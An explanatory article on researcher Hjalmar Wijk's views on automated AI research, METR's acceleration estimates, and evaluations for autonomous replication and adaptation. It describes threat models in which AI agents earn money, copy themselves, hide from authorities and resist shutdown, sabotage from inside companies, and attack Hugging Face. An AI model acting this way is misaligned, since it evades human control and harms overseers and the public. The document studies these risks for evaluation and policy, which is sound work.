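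A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is the only listed author, so the estimate is the organisation's and not Wijk's.

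If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more training compute. If each had contributed half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour.

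Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, and her result depends heavily on how much labour and computing power each contribute. The argument is Cotra's, though Wijk commented on her post.

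METR's estimate also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

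## What risks does Wijk see in automating AI research?

In the RE-Bench paper, Wijk and 21 co-authors write that language models already speed up AI research, and that people increasingly worry about AI systems taking over the whole process with minimal human involvement. Several AI developers and governments wanted tests that would warn them before this happened, in time to secure the models and restrict their use. The team built RE-Bench to provide such a warning.

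They argue that if agents do much worse than human experts with the same resources, they probably can't replace those experts. But agents that match the experts on RE-Bench may still be unable to do their jobs, because the benchmark covers so little of real research. Now that the best agents pass nearly every problem, RE-Bench can no longer show that they are well short of automating research.

Wijk has given his own views in forum posts and replies over several years. In an early comment, he argued that safety researchers should concentrate on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon. If the field keeps growing, many more people will have worked on the problem by the time AI arrives in 20 years than if it arrives in five, so each person's contribution matters more in the five-year case. He guessed that this made work aimed a decade further ahead 20 times less valuable. The later problem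 might also be twice as tractable, which would make the work ten times less valuable per decade overall. The argument does not assume that AI will probably arrive soon.

### A danger threshold for replication

ARC Evals' early tests did not establish how much more capable AI agents would have to be before autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became a serious risk. Wijk tried to work this out in an August 2023 post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*. The post gives his own views, not those of ARC Evals, and he compared its status to that of a talk at a lab meeting.

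In this scenario, an AI earns money, uses it to buy computing power and runs more copies of itself. It adapts to obstacles, partly by doing research and improving itself, and it stays hidden or secure enough that the authorities can't stop it. Wijk thought it would be very hard to put a limit on the harm such a system could do. It might control billions of dollars, it would have no human moral constraints, and it could deliberately get better at whatever made it most dangerous, such as designing biological weapons.

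Nobody can test in a laboratory whether an AI would amass billions of dollars or evade the police for years, so Wijk adopted four assumptions that make the test easier to pass. The AI only has to go from one copy to a few, and evaluators assume that it could continue from there. It only has to be plausibly able to withstand attempts to shut it down. It has to cope with changes that a year might bring, such as a website closing, but not with a society reorganised to keep AI systems out. Where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, evaluators assume that circumstances favour the AI.

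All four assumptions make false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely. Even with them, a full evaluation would be expensive and depend on difficult judgement calls, so Wijk proposed using sets of well-defined tasks instead. Almost any system capable of ARA could do the easier tasks, but a system might manage ARA without being able to do all of the harder ones. A developer could promise never to train a model that someone could use to build an agent that passed, say, 50% of the harder tasks. Wijk didn't derive the 50% from any measurement. He thought worrying results should lead to a closer investigation, since passing the tasks wouldn't prove that a system was capable of ARA.

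Several of the harder tasks were ordinary machine-learning engineering, which agents have since become much better at. A developer who had adopted Wijk's example as a strict rule in 2023 might well have had to stop by now. Yet METR's 2026 risk report concluded that agents inside the leading companies could not have made a rogue operation highly robust. This suggests that the threshold was conservative, as Wijk intended, but also that a company keeping to such a threshold may have to stop before its agents can do this.

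### What agents lacked, and what companies should promise

In March 2024, Wijk argued that existing models did not yet count as artificial general intelligence. He was willing to bet very strongly that an average person would earn more than an average agent based on GPT-4, even if the world had as much infrastructure for AI workers as for human ones. Many people also did far better than any agent on METR's tasks, although he admitted that METR had mostly tested American technology professionals and that most people can't code. Finally, he said that randomly chosen people would form societies and build companies if given the right incentives, but a group of GPT-4 copies would not.

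Newer models have long surpassed the ones in these comparisons. In 2026 he investigated an attack on Hugging Face by agents that had worked together for days, which is far beyond what GPT-4 could do, though still far short of founding a society. He also said in that discussion that the missing skills might be fairly easy to add and could then lead to rapid recursive improvement, and that remark has held up better.

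If progress could speed up that suddenly, a company would need to decide in advance when to stop. The criteria for a real scaling policy that Wijk posted on LessWrong in May 2024 included red lines of this kind. According to a commenter's summary, they also included regular updates to the policy, evaluations and some form of accountability, which would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping its word. Wijk did not insist on every item. He also observed that most existing policies focused on when a company may build a more capable model and how it must contain it, while their commitments about releasing models were usually vague. This is the right emphasis for automated research, because a model can do a company's research without ever being released.

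The commenter reduced most of the list to one promise, that the company will not cross a specified red line until it has published a new policy and given the public a fixed period to examine it. Anthropic came closest at the time by saying it would publish a new policy before building models at a higher capability level, which it called ASL-4, but as far as the commenter knew, it had not promised the public any time to respond.

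### Could people shut down rogue AIs?

In June 2024 a researcher at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argued in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* that the field was neglecting this danger. An AI that could earn more than its computing power cost could pay for copies of itself, which could then pay for more. The researcher gave a 60% chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control once AI systems could adapt fully, hide and resist being shut down.

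One commenter took the opposite view, arguing that rogue AIs would have to hide at the edges of society while trying to keep up with companies that had far more computing power. The commenter was much more worried about the millions of other AI systems that those companies would be trusting with sensitive work, including improving AI itself, and that might have goals nobody intended. On this view, ARA was a convenient benchmark because it was easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, but people had started to mistake it for the danger itself.

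Wijk accepted much of this. He agreed it would be surprising if rogue AIs could compete with legitimate companies, unless something slowed the companies down. He defended the narrower claim that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down fully, even with a concerted global effort. They would need to get chips, keep them running and evade the authorities. He thought this would be challenging but would not take superhuman ability, and pointed out that insurgencies and hacker networks have historically been very hard to eliminate.

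He limited his claim to whether rogue AIs could persist. He did not say that they would get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and he expected their position to worsen as people took more care over who received new chips. He also did not say that these skills alone would let an AI take over or cause significant damage, and he declined to defend the idea that "somewhat dumb AI agents" copying themselves into a massive disaster should be a main focus of the field.

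Wijk did think tests of these skills could be useful. He wrote that if an AI clearly could not do the security work needed to keep itself running, this would be a fairly strong argument that it posed no threat. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated OpenAI's agents with him two years later, objected that an AI doesn't need to escape to cause serious problems. Its developer might give it wide access to internal systems with few controls, and it could do harm there even if it lacked the skills to keep running outside. Greenblatt added that the risk from such a limited AI did not seem that bad. Wijk agreed that he had "made too broad a claim" and restricted it to rogue agents operating independently.

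This concession matters more for automated research than the rest of the exchange does, because an agent that does a company's research needs access to the company's code and computing power, and perhaps to the systems that train the agent's successor. A test showing that the agent could not survive on its own reveals little about what it could sabotage from inside the company.

METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* later in 2024. METR's *Sitemap* lists the post without an author, so it is safer to read it as the organisation's position than as Wijk's.

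### How far one company's speed-up spreads

In March 2025, Wijk commented on an estimate that automated research would make algorithmic progress 15 times as fast. He noticed that it seemed to assume automated systems would control most of the computing power behind this progress.

Suppose instead that only one company automates its research. It owns 10% of that computing power and produces 30% of the algorithmic progress it benefits from, while the other 70% comes from rivals, universities and open-source developers. The 15-fold speed-up then applies only to the 30%. As an illustration, if everyone else continues at the old pace, the total is:

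0.3 × 15 + 0.7 = 5.2

The company's progress would be 5.2 times as fast, about a third of the original estimate.

Wijk called the point a "maybe distracting technicality" and guessed that it would matter less in practice. If the leading company was far ahead, it would already be producing most of its own progress. Otherwise, its rivals would be close behind and would automate at about the same time. If 80% of progress gets automated, an invented figure, the result in either case is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2, or 12.2. According to the reply, the leading companies do produce most algorithmic progress, but it is less clear how much the leader gains from companies slightly behind it. Losing that contribution could slow progress substantially, though the leader might also be able to acquire those companies' GPUs.

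The calculation treats the two kinds of progress as interchangeable, so a company can make up for slow progress elsewhere by doing more itself. If the company has to wait for outside ideas instead, work that used to take 100 days would still take 72, with 70 days spent waiting and 2 days spent on the part that took 30 before automation. The company would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

In November 2025, Wijk posted a thread on X about the threat models he focuses on, and said he expected many of his colleagues to disagree with it.

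### How other researchers see the risk

Whether slow steps hold back the fast ones also divides the wider field. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Greenblatt is one of the authors. They describe four ways in which automation could go:

- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the research and each improvement speeds up the next. A 20% boost to productivity becomes tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, while human involvement falls towards zero.
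- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the process going and capabilities level off.
- Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts that AI can't do limit the speed of the whole, as in the 100-day example.
- In an expanding pie, progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

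Wijk's 2024 remark about rapid recursive improvement describes something like the explosion. His comment a year later shows that he doesn't take a large multiplier at face value.

The workshop's participants found that evidence might not settle in advance whether progress will explode or plateau. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. When models automated more tasks, someone expecting a plateau could answer that these were the easiest to specify and check. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is also consistent with either the start of an explosion or a fast stretch that ends at a bottleneck.

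Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies. Some thought that an AI good enough to automate AI research would obviously be good at many other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. In that case governments would have some time to respond after AI research was automated and before everyone else felt the effects.

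Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar split when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One researcher who used to work at a leading company said that people inside had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress.

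Despite this split, 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were not a random sample of the field. The team invited 182 people, many of them found through personal contacts or their work on self-improving AI, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that automation would amplify every other risk from AI, and in 17 they worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Toner and colleagues similarly warn that people would have less oversight of the research and less time to react to its results.

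Both groups also worried about secrecy. Participants in the CSET workshop thought that an enormous acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects until its systems began operating outside. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to keep such models to themselves, but in their breakdown they put it at half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. The main argument that companies would release the models was that those needing to raise billions of dollars have to show investors some revenue.

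The researchers disagreed about red lines, which Wijk had included in his criteria for a serious policy. One objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to represent. Wijk had faced this problem with his ARA threshold in 2023, and had responded by choosing cautious tasks and treating a bad result as a reason to look more closely. Another researcher thought that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight and might block useful progress. That objection is fair when the line is cautious and companies can't revise it.

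Almost all of them favoured some form of transparency. Toner and colleagues suggest what companies could disclose, including how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, the size of the tasks they delegate to AI, and how they divide research spending between staff and computing power. Outsiders currently depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. This makes Wijk's demand for accountability hard to meet, because a company can withhold evidence that it has crossed a red line.
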